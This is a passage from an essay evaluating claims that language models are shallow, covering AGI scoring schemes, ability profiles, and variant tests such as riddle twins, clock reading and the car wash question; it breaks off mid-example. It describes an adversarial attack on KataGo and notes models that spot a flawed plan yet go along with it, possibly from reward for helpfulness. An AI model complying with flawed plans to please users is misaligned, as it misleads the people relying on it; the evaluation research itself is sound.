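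Millière and Rathkopf's own account allows for such a discovery. They agree that a system that added by looking up sums in an enormous memorised table would not be competent at addition, because it could not answer any sum missing from the table. They object to the table because it cannot deal with new cases, not because people add differently, and Marcus and other critics make a similar objection to language models.

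## Uneven abilities compared with a person's

Some people call a language model shallow because it can win an Olympiad medal and then misread a clock, a gap in ability that no competent adult has. This complaint is the easiest to turn into a criterion. The criterion needs a list of the abilities that competent adults have, a way to test each one, and a rule for how well a system must do on the tests. Psychologists worked out much of the list during the last century, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule.

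### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll list

When psychologists give people many different mental tests, some tests correlate with each other more closely than the general factor g predicts, as the two mathematical tests did in the example above. To describe these clusters, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges mental abilities in three layers, with g at the top. Below it are broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (working out unfamiliar problems), crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned), memory and processing speed. The bottom layer has dozens of narrow abilities, such as linking a name to a face. From the late 1990s onwards, the publishers of almost all the major clinical intelligence tests revised them to fit this scheme, whether or not they said so.

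The theory describes how people differ from one another, which limits its use here. Factor analysis separates two abilities when some people are good at one and bad at the other. If all adults shared some capacity for making sense of things to the same degree, factor analysis would have missed it, and that capacity might be what people find lacking in a chatbot. The list is still a good place to start, because psychologists based it on a huge range of tests and drew it up long before language models existed, so they didn't choose the abilities to make the models look good or bad.

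### Turning the list into a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. Hendrycks's 32 co-authors include Kevin McGrew, a specialist in the theory, and Gary Marcus, who had called language models shallow. The paper lists ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and counts 100% as AGI. It leaves out physical skills and the specialised know-how that employers pay for, because the definition is meant to cover human-level AI rather than AI that could run an economy.

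They graded GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025. Each ability is worth 10 points:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
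| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, other people's beliefs, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing words, sounds and images for a short time | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from one session to another | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, and not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, reasoning about and generating images | 0 | 4 |
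| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple things quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Within each ability, Hendrycks and colleagues award a few points for each narrower skill, usually with a pass mark. A model earns both points for science if it would get the top grade in American college-level school exams in two of physics, chemistry and biology. It earns both points for deduction if it reaches the human level of 86% on a set of logic problems. They test induction with puzzles in which a grid of shapes has one piece missing, presented once as pictures and once as verbal descriptions. On each version, the model earns nothing for a score below the human median, one point for a score between the median and the 90th percentile, and two points above that. They award one more point for adaptation, tested with a card game. The player has to work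 out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong", and then notice when the rule changes without warning. The model earns the point if it makes fewer than fifteen errors.

The tests of memory storage take place in a new session, with outside tools switched off. A grader might introduce the model to several fictional people or read it a short story, give it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then ask for one person's name or the point of the story. GPT-5 showed no appreciable ability to do this. To earn the four points for not inventing facts, a model must give false answers to fewer than 5% of a set of short factual questions without looking anything up. GPT-5 did not earn them either.

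Most published tests of language models consist of a fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues instead describe tasks and let graders use the best questions available at the time. They advise graders to reword the questions in case a developer has trained the model on the originals. This approach should help the definition stay useful even if developers try to train for it. It also means two graders may reach different totals, which the team accepts. Anyone can grade a model by hand, except on the two sets of grid puzzles that the team keeps private.

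Few people seem to have taken up the offer. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought no system was likely to reach 100% within a year. In August 2026, their website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no scores for Astra, Fable 5.2 or any other 2026 model have turned up elsewhere. This is a pity, because the claims of September 2026 were vague and this definition is one of the few exact enough to check them against.

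### What GPT-5 is missing

The 43 points that GPT-5 lost give a fair idea of what this definition counts as a gap. It lost 16 on tasks that involve sight or sound: six for visual processing, four for auditory processing, and six for working memory, where it got full marks for text. It lost another ten for memory storage, seven for speed, six for retrieval, and one for general knowledge. It lost the remaining three for on-the-spot reasoning, which seems closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares meant by "deeper mental gears".

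So by this count, nearly all of GPT-5's distance from AGI comes from poor eyesight and hearing, forgetfulness, slowness, and a tendency to make things up. Plenty of people have some of these problems. We might find them hard to work with, especially if they had several at once, but we wouldn't call them shallow.

Perhaps the three points for reasoning deserve more weight. GPT-5 scored zero on the card game, which requires a player to drop a rule that has stopped working. A model fails in much the same way when it gives the trick answer to a riddle that no longer has a trick. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted all ten abilities equally because, although fluid reasoning strongly predicts people's scores on other mental tests, nobody knows whether it does so in AI systems. Equal weights are sensible for someone who doesn't know which abilities matter most, but they leave out the opinion, held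 by people who call a model shallow, that some abilities matter more than others.

Clock reading also has little effect on the total score. It is one of five visual reasoning tests, and a model has to score above 80% on all five to earn two points. GPT-5 earned neither point. If a developer fixed only its clock reading, one of the best-known examples of shallowness would be gone, but its total score would still be 57%.

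### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

GPT-5's total is 57%, but whether that puts it more than halfway to being a well-educated adult depends on how one combines the ten scores. There are several reasonable ways to combine them.

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the scores, which amounts to taking their arithmetic mean. A point gained on one ability then makes up for a point lost on any other, so a system with no memory could compensate by being faster. At the opposite extreme, one could count only the lowest score, on the grounds that a system is only as capable as its weakest ability. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its total would also be zero, however well it did in mathematics.

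The geometric mean is a compromise, calculated for ten scores by multiplying them together and taking the tenth root. Doubling one score makes up for halving another, so a system's strengths can offset a moderate weakness, but a score is harder to offset the closer it is to zero. A score of zero can't be offset at all, because it makes the whole product zero. GPT-5's nine scores other than memory, written as fractions, multiply to about 0.0073. If its memory score were 0.01, the product of all ten would be about 0.000073, which has a tenth root of 0.39, or 39%. The table below shows how the total changes with the memory score.

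| GPT-5's score for memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as graded) | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 57% | 31% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 57% | 39% | 1% |
| 10% | 58% | 49% | 10% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 30% |

The geometric mean behaves oddly near zero. Raising the memory score from 0% to 0.1% adds 31 points, although no user could notice the difference. Raising it from 0.1% to 30% would transform the model but adds only 23 points. The grading is also too coarse to show which of the top three rows is right. Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-5's memory storage at 0% in their results and "near 0%" in their discussion. That is reasonable when they are adding scores up, since the difference doesn't affect the total, but a geometric mean would depend almost entirely on it. The pass marks make this worse, because a model that just misses every pass mark for a skill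 gets the same zero as a model that can't do it at all.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to avoid choosing between these rules by averaging over many of them. They all belong to one family, the generalized means. Given scores x₁ to xₙ and an exponent p, the mean is

((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. The lower p is, the less strengths can make up for weaknesses. Fourati calculates the mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. A system with ten equal scores has the same mean whatever p is, while an uneven system's mean drops as p falls.

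He applied this to an earlier version of the scores, which gave GPT-5 58% instead of 57%. GPT-4 scored 7% and GPT-5 scored 24%. He also tested a hypothetical successor with memory storage raised to 30% and everything else unchanged, and its score rose substantially. When he used 17 ordinary AI benchmarks in place of the ten abilities, he again found that models with similar averages could differ sharply in how evenly they performed.

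Fourati argues that strengths shouldn't hide a severe weakness, because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and learning needs somewhere to keep what has been learned. Hendrycks and colleagues agree, and they object to their own total score about as strongly as he does. They compare the mind to an engine that is only as good as its worst part, admit that a simple total can obscure a critical failure, and recommend publishing the whole ability profile alongside it.

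However, the total from his replacement depends heavily on a number he chose for convenience. He sets zero scores to one millionth so that a single zero doesn't make the total zero, but there is no psychological reason to prefer a millionth to a hundredth. With GPT-5's published scores, a floor of one millionth gives a total of about 23%, while a floor of one hundredth gives about 36%. That difference is almost as large as the progress he finds between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

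He also points out that his 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model scored roughly 10% and 18%, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a set of hard reasoning questions. These matches are not good evidence, because a model's score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles, and easier ones would have matched the 57% instead. It would be more convincing if his measure ranked many models in the order in which they later succeeded at new tasks.

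The same difficulty comes up inside each ability. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is a sum that includes the zero for adaptation, and when Fourati combined the parts with a weighted geometric mean instead, the score fell to 19%. Graders can always find a zero if they divide abilities finely enough, in people as well as in models. A well-educated adult who can't carry a tune has a zero for one small part of auditory processing, and an adult who is completely blind has a zero for most of visual processing. A rule that lets no strength compensate for a zero would count neither as generally intelligent.

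### How uneven people are

Showing that a system has gaps no competent adult has requires knowing what gaps competent adults have. The grading above doesn't establish this. Its pass marks come from many different sources, and most people couldn't get full marks. A perfect score requires competition-level algebra, multivariate calculus, a place in the top tenth on the grid puzzles, and the ability to generate a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a degree. Their threshold therefore fails the first requirement for a definition, that it count ordinary people as general.

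Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 deals with this more directly. Burnell and colleagues say that earlier efforts lack robust comparisons with people. They would give a large sample of adults the same tests as the system, so its score for each ability could be a percentile, the percentage of people it outperforms. They would present these percentiles as a "cognitive profile" without adding them up.

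Their ten abilities, or "faculties", are also different. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic ones to work together. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but would measure it separately. Metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking, may be the most useful addition. Mollick and Marcus complain that models don't find their own mistakes, which sounds like poor metacognition, and the older list doesn't score that separately.

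Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles. A system below the human median on one or more of ten faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses" and would probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample at anything.

These requirements are stricter than they sound when applied to people. Suppose people's scores on the ten faculties follow bell curves and correlate with one another at 0.5, roughly the average for human mental tests. Each score can then be treated as the sum of a part common to all ten and a separate part that varies just as much. Someone beats the median on every faculty only if their common part is larger than the worst of their ten separate shortfalls. The common part must therefore be the largest of eleven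 independent numbers drawn from the same distribution, which happens one time in eleven. The other ten people in eleven would have a significant cognitive weakness by this standard.

The same assumptions imply that a typical person's weakest faculty is at about the 14th percentile and their strongest at about the 86th. A fair test of the complaint about unevenness would compare a system with that spread. A system whose worst faculty was at the 14th percentile would be no more uneven than a typical person, whereas one at the 99th percentile for problem solving and the 1st for memory would have the kind of profile people call jagged. Burnell and colleagues do not claim that AGI begins at the median or any other percentile, so they could adopt this comparison without changing their method.

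No real system appears to have a published profile of this kind. The three in the DeepMind paper are for imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests are inadequate, partly because many are public, and that there are large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When they announced the framework, they also launched a contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, to build the missing tests. So far the framework is a plan for measuring unevenness, and it is least developed for some of the faculties that current complaints are about.

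An earlier DeepMind framework, *Levels of AGI* (2023), uses the word "depth" in a different sense, which can cause confusion. As Krakauer describes it, the framework separates depth, meaning performance on particular tasks, from breadth, meaning the range of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, notes that the levels correspond to human percentiles, though exactly how remains open. In this sense, a chess program that beats everyone alive has the maximum depth. People who call a language model shallow usually grant that it performs extremely well at some tasks but mean that something is still missing, so a high level of "depth" in the 2023 sense doesn't contradict them.

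### A person who fails the test

Severe amnesia is the clearest problem for this criterion. After an injury, a well-educated woman might be unable to form new lasting memories but keep all her other abilities. If she gets zero for forming new memories and full marks for the other nine abilities, her scores add up to 90%. Her geometric mean and lowest score are both zero, and Fourati's measure, with its floor of one millionth, gives about 38%.

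Most of us would say that she is badly disabled but that her intelligence is as general as ever. The rules Fourati prefers because they expose severe weaknesses therefore give the wrong result for her. Adding up the scores gives a better result, but only because this method is lenient about a missing ability, and it would be just as lenient towards a system with no reasoning.

Her memory worked while she was acquiring her abilities, but this doesn't set her apart from a language model, which acquired its abilities in training and stopped learning when training ended. If past learning is enough to make her general, a model's lack of memory can't by itself be what makes it shallow. A better objection is that AGI was supposed to mean a healthy adult's range of abilities, and she lacks part of it. Hendrycks and colleagues take roughly this view, describing a system that scores 90% without memory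 storage as functionally impaired by a form of "amnesia". This impairment is a good reason to require memory in a machine meant to take over people's work, even if developers can hide part of the problem by letting it reread very long texts. But a lack of memory doesn't explain why GPT-5 seemed shallow to someone in a ten-minute conversation that didn't require long-term memory.

People who lose their sight or hearing also keep their general intelligence, and Burnell and colleagues allow that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Apart from memory storage and everything that depends on sight or sound, GPT-5 loses points mostly for speed and for inventing facts. Inventing facts is the more interesting of the two, because a person who confidently described Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, where he never fought, would strike us as shallow, or at least as not caring whether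 what they said was true.

### A system that might pass it

A system could also pass and still seem shallow. Suppose a developer repairs each gap on the list separately. One component stores what users say, another reads clocks and mazes, another keeps rhythm, and extra training teaches the model to play the card game. The system then scores 100% and really can do every listed task, but the repairs may not have improved its ability to do anything else.

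The list works for people because nobody prepares for it in this way. Human abilities are correlated, so a psychologist who tests a few dozen narrow ones can predict others. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations may not hold for AI systems, and repairing a system's gaps one by one is likely to break any that do. From the repaired system's score of 100%, a user could infer that it had passed those tests, but very little about how well it would do the next thing they asked. It might still produce an accurate but joyless course, or a 182-page research paper.

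One decent answer to this is that many tasks on the list use several abilities at once, so repairing each ability separately may not be enough. To answer questions about a three-hour film, a system has to see, hear and remember together, and DeepMind's two composite faculties are meant to test such combinations. Another decent answer is that if users could find no gap in a system's abilities, on the list or off it, the complaint about unevenness would have been met. That seems right, but having no such gap is a much stronger condition than passing a list of tests, however long. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to show how scores on the ten faculties relate to success at real tasks. Until they do, a perfect profile is weak evidence that a system has no other gaps.

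Someone who suspected that a system had been repaired in this way could add more abilities to the list, but the developer could repair those too. A quicker test would be to slightly change a task that the system already does perfectly.

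## Failure on small changes to a solved problem

Someone who can work out how many apples Anna has left after giving away three of her ten can also solve the same problem about Ben and his pears. If they couldn't, we would suspect that they had only memorized the answer. People who call a language model shallow because it fails on slightly changed versions of problems it has solved suspect the same of the model.

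A variant test checks for this failure by changing a problem the system already solves. Some changes should leave the answer the same, such as a new name, a typing error or an irrelevant detail. Others change the answer but not the method for finding it. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) sets sensible conditions for changing the answer to a logic puzzle. The new puzzle should look much like the old one, depend on the same principle, be about as hard, and have exactly one answer, which must differ from the old answer. A system that merely repeats a stored answer will then get the new puzzle wrong.

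### The doctor riddle

*Decoding Stumpers* (2023) gives the usual version of the surgeon riddle. A father and son are in a traffic accident. The father dies, and the surgeon who sees the injured boy cries out that he is "my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother, which people miss if they picture surgeons as men. If the mother dies in the crash instead, the surgeon can simply be the boy's father. Models of 2025 were notorious for still answering that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Soffer, Sorin and colleagues found the same kind of error when they ran altered puzzles and medical-ethics cases ten times each on seven models. Mind Matters (2025) quotes their report that the models often gave the "expected" answer and ignored the details of the case.

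*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested this habit more systematically. The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and wrote a twin for each that looks similar but has no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the twin, he rides out on Monday, which is possible because Monday is the next day.

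Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the twins. A hundred adults averaged 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the twins. The overall averages were almost the same, 67.9% for the models and 65.8% for the people, so a test that mixed riddles and twins would have shown little difference between them. Of the models' wrong answers on the twins, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

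Fascendini and colleagues suspect that the models were remembering answers. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The best model at this task continued 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Models did better on the riddles they had memorised, and worse on the altered twins of those riddles. We would expect this pattern if the models were remembering answers, although only evidence from inside the models could confirm that they were.

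These results should be treated with some caution. The models answered without "thinking mode", which lets a model write out intermediate steps before it replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the others, with 91% overall. Some of the twins are also strange questions. Asked how it is possible to have ten peaches, lose three and end up with seven, a cooperative listener may well look for a catch. Most people in the study didn't look for one, but most also didn't know the riddles, and Fascendini and colleagues excluded the eight answers from people who did. Someone who has told the cowboy riddle for years might also say that the horse is called Sunday, and would be a better comparison with a model that has memorised the riddle.

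### Clocks

Some models read a clock correctly at one time but misread it when the hands move. *Lost in Time* (2025) tested seven models on clocks set to the exact hour. All seven misread two o'clock, four o'clock and five o'clock, but only one misread twelve o'clock. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tend to answer "10:10" whatever the clock shows. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so for 73% of photographs of real clocks, and GPT-5 for more than 20%. Watch advertisements usually set the hands at ten past ten, so the models may have seen that time more often than any other. Someone who tested a model only on such advertisements might wrongly conclude that it can tell the time.

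Models have improved at this since then. ClockBench is a set of clock faces that people read correctly about 90% of the time. When it came out in 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3% and GPT-5 scored 8.4%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the top model's score as 50.1%, still about 40 points below people. Scores for the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, do not seem to be public. Models may have improved further, because *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to check what time computer-generated clocks show, and researchers would be unlikely to choose models they expected to be wrong half the time.

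### KataGo

In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. In the attack on KataGo, the attacker lets the program join its stones into a ring around some of the attacker's, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the attack works even when KataGo looks ahead with up to ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers learned to carry it out by hand and beat several superhuman programs.

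KataGo's developer then trained the program on positions from such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 program. The developer added positions from that attack to the training data, and another new version won 56% of its games against the May 2024 program. People can easily handle the shapes in these games. The later attacks won less often than the first, so the training had helped. These results are two years old, so the flaw may be gone by now.

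Calling this a small change is a little misleading, though, because the attackers trained a program against a fixed copy of KataGo to find the positions it handled worst. Nobody has done that to a human champion, and people have blind spots too, such as optical illusions. The case is still awkward for KataGo's defenders because amateurs see the error at once, whereas an error that only a stronger player could exploit would not have been embarrassing.

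### Two ways to score a variant test

The obvious measure is the drop in accuracy from the original problems to the variants. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024) measured this drop by generating new versions of mathematics problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), from researchers at Apple, became the best-known test of this kind. It altered school arithmetic problems, in some cases by adding an irrelevant detail. In an example quoted in The Yale Review, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but it is tempting to subtract the five smaller kiwis. All the models tested did substantially worse on such problems. Those models are now long out of date, but people still quote the result as if it described current ones.

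A drop is an average, so it doesn't show whether the failures are spread across many problems or concentrated in a few. The second measure is the share of families in which the system solves every variant, where a family is an original problem together with all its variants. Suppose each family has five variants and the system gets each kind of variant right 90% of the time. If its failures are independent, it will solve all five variants in about 59% of families (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If it always fails on the same families, it will solve all five in 90% of them.

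| How the failures fall | Accuracy on variants | Families solved in every variant |
|---|---|---|
| Always in the same families | 90% | 90% |
| Independently | 90% | 59% |
| Never twice in one family | 90% | 50% |

All three systems have the same drop, but they are very different to work with. If the failures always fall in the same families, a user can learn which kinds of problem to avoid. If they are scattered, seeing the system solve a problem gives the user little assurance about the next version of that problem, which is what people complain about when they say a model doesn't really understand. But scattered failures can also come from ordinary carelessness. A person who slips on one sum in ten will get all five right only 59% of the time, and we wouldn't say they can't add. A tester can check whether the wording is causing a failure by asking exactly the same question several times,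 because the failure will then keep coming back, whereas a slip will come and go.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, report both measures. They showed models short computer programs from a public test and asked what each would output. For 684 programs, they then changed the input ten times. The fourth column below is not from their paper. It shows how many programs each model would have got entirely right if its failures had been independent.

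| Model | Original input | New inputs | All ten right, if failures were independent | All ten right, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 10% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 71% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 94% | 97.2% |

GPT-5 Nano's accuracy barely drops, but the second measure shows that it fails on at least one input for about one program in six. For every model, fewer programs had a failure than independent errors would produce, so the failures cluster in particular programs.

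GPT-5.2's large drop is odd because GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model, held up better. Spiess and colleagues suspect that the way OpenAI compressed the small model made it more robust, but their own figures suggest that GPT-5.2 may well have seen the published answers. It scored 99% on the published questions in the published format, and between 75% and 80% on nearly everything else. Its score fell to about 76% when they kept the original input and only renamed the variables, when they rearranged the code without changing what it does, and when they left the programs alone and gave the model longer instructions. They also used each model's default settings, so some models may have reasoned for longer than others before answering. By either measure, Gemini 3 Pro isn't shallow about short programs.

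### Stating a concept and then misapplying it

A family can also consist of different uses of one idea. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin with why exams work for people. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in a predictable way, so a few good questions expose the mistake. A keystone is their term for a smallest set of questions that no person could get entirely right without understanding the concept. Potemkin understanding, named after the sham villages, means answering the keystone correctly and still having the concept wrong.

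Formally, they define an interpretation f of a concept as a function that marks each relevant text as a valid use of the concept (1) or not (0). The correct interpretation is f\*. A system has potemkin understanding if its f agrees with f\* on the whole keystone but differs from f\* elsewhere. Exams written for people are valid tests of models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

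The main experiment tested whether models that could define a concept could also use it. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They then had to judge whether examples fit the concept, produce new examples, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time both at producing examples and at editing them. Their error score for recognising examples was 0.55 on a scale where random guessing scores 1, which means about 28% of the answers were wrong. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a verse with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't rhyme.

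People who complain that models are shallow will recognise that last example. But the argument assumes that a person who can define a concept also understands it, and Mancoridis and colleagues did not test any people. They say that someone who understood the concepts would not make these errors. That is plausible for the rhyme but less so for the rest of the list, since plenty of students can define a Shakespearean sonnet and would fail to write one in proper metre. People are also uneven at judging answers. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), 195 people solved problems and graded other solutions, and they did worst at noticing flawed reasoning behind a correct answer.

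Mancoridis and colleagues also tested a tougher keystone that required several correct judgements of examples as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only slightly better on further questions. This makes it less likely that the choice of keystone explains the result, but without human scores we can't tell how far the models were from a typical student. The models are also old, so it would be well worth repeating the experiment on 2026 models, with people taking the same tests.

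### Variant tests on newer models

Surface changes still lower models' scores, though often not by much. Across six multiple-choice tests, *Brittlebench* (2026) found average drops of 0.4 to 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 to 9.3 points for GPT-5, depending on the type of change. Reasoning before answering doesn't always help. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's score in thinking mode by about 15 points, the largest drop among the leading systems tested, though the experiment used only 100 questions. *AgentPerturb* (2026) changed one thing at a time in longer tasks that models carry out with software tools. Models with identical scores on the unchanged tasks could drop by very different amounts, so those scores did not show which models were fragile.

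In the riddle's 2026 successor, a user wants to wash their car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 or 100 metres away. Walking is the sensible answer for almost any other errand that short, and many models recommended it here too, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,145 questions on this pattern, in which numbers and practical details distract from the fact that the plan cannot work. In one question, a person wants to carry water in a slotted spoon. In another, a person wants to prevent yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap on 54.8% of the questions. It went along with the impossible plan without objection on 31.1%, and pointed out the problem but helped anyway on 13.5%. GPT-5.5 avoided the trap on 45.5%.

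These rates are weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting their questions until a strong model failed on them. They state that the test exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how common they are. Their follow-up questions are more useful because they show that the models often had knowledge they didn't use. When asked about the relevant fact alone, without the task, models that had noticed the problem but gone along with the plan could often supply it.

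### People fail on altered questions too

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, though they know it was Noah. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) found that an early ChatGPT also overlooked substitutions like this. In another well-known problem, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The intuitive answer for the ball's price is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-3 made the same sort of mistake on new versions of the problem, and that the mistake had largely disappeared by GPT-4.

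The car wash question has the clearest human figures. For Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a polling service asked 10,000 people the question, and only 71.5% correctly chose to drive. They did better than 48 of the 53 models, but GPT-5 was about as reliable as they were, answering correctly seven times out of ten. Opper sells access to AI models, and some respondents probably weren't paying attention, since this was a quick online poll. Even so, if failing this question proves that a system lacks general intelligence, more than a quarter of the respondents lack it too.

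Defenders of the criterion reply that people and models fail in different ways. The riddle experiment supports them, since people were mostly too literal about real riddles while models saw tricks in plain questions. But some of the contrast is weaker than it looks, because the car wash questions suggest that models often know the answer and fail to apply it, just as people do when they miss the error in the Moses question.

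A more convincing difference is that people usually act on the problem once they notice it. Someone who realises that the car has to be at the car wash won't set off without it. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, pointed out the trap and carried on regardless in 44% of Wu and colleagues' questions. People sometimes go along with plans they know are foolish, usually to avoid an argument, and models may have learned to do something similar because they were rewarded for helpful answers. If so, the fault is more one of character than of understanding. GPT-4o's failed rhyme is harder to explain this way, because the request didn't call for a verse that didn't rhyme.

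### When developers fix each failure

People often used to point out language models' weaknesses by asking them to count the letters in a word. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted correctly 80.3% of the time when they answered at once and 99.3% when they reasoned at length. Failures do get fixed, so a critic who relies on a list of them will eventually run out of examples.

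Some fixes are fragile. Jo (2026) found in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered the car wash question correctly when asked it plainly, but did so in 85% of attempts when the instructions made it set out the situation and the task first. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts with the same instructions, but in at most 30% of attempts when they were placed inside the longer instructions of a real product. KataGo's repairs were similarly fragile, since each one blocked the known attack but left room for a new one.

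So a definition should specify a way of making new variants after training has finished, rather than name particular ones. The measure would be how long a capable tester takes to find a problem that most people would solve and the system does not. This resembles Chollet's rule about easy problems, except that the tester has to stay close to something the system already does well. The search will be short if a developer has fixed only the published failures. If it gets longer with each new model, while the tester remains free to try any variant, the models are becoming less shallow in this sense, whatever training produced the change. Testers would have to search just as hard for people's failures, because people get the Moses question wrong at the first attempt.

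A system could pass such a test without being general, as a pocket calculator does when it solves every variant of a sum. The test also must start from a problem the system has already solved, so it can't measure how well the system would perform on a task unlike any it has seen.

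## Learning an unfamiliar task quickly

People who call a language model shallow may mean that it is skilled only where its developers trained it heavily. To check this, a tester has to give it an unfamiliar task and measure how much practice it needs, because even a very limited program can become excellent at one thing with enough practice.

### How developers can buy skill

François Chollet, who proposed the rule about easy problems, set out the best-known version of this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). An engineer who wants a program to play a game well can write good strategies into it or let it practise on millions of games. Chollet argues that with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, the program can reach almost any level of skill. Its results, like Deep Blue's at chess, then reflect the engineer's knowledge and resources, and are weak evidence of how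 well it would do at a different game.

Chollet concludes that skill at a task, however hard, does not prove intelligence. He proposes to measure how efficiently a system learns tasks that neither it nor its developers had prepared for. We already judge people somewhat like this. If two students get the same mark in Latin, one after a month of lessons and the other after three years, we expect the first to do better when they both start Greek. So the proposal does well on Carnap's requirement of fruitfulness, at least for people, because it lets us predict something we could not predict from the marks alone.

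### The formula

For a single task, Chollet's measure is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

The full version averages this over the courses of training that would bring the system to the required skill. It then averages over a range of tasks, with more weight on those that matter more.

Chollet defines everything except skill in terms of the shortest computer program that could do the task at the required level. Prior knowledge is the fraction of that program that the system already has when it starts. It is 0 for a system that knows nothing relevant and 1 for a system that could already do the task. Experience is the fraction that the system receives as new, relevant information during practice. Useless information, such as the contents of a telephone directory, doesn't count against the system.

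Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test goes beyond the practice. Take the shortest program that would handle all the practice examples perfectly. The difficulty is the fraction of the full solution that someone with that program would still lack. It is 0 if the practice program already solves the test and 1 if it is no help. (Chollet's wording at one point suggests the opposite, but this is what his formula gives.)

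Suppose three systems learn a new card game, and each ends up winning 80% of its hands. One plays twenty hands. Another plays 20,000, which cover most situations in the test. The last also plays only twenty, but its developers had built in a good deal of knowledge about card games. With invented numbers, the formula gives:

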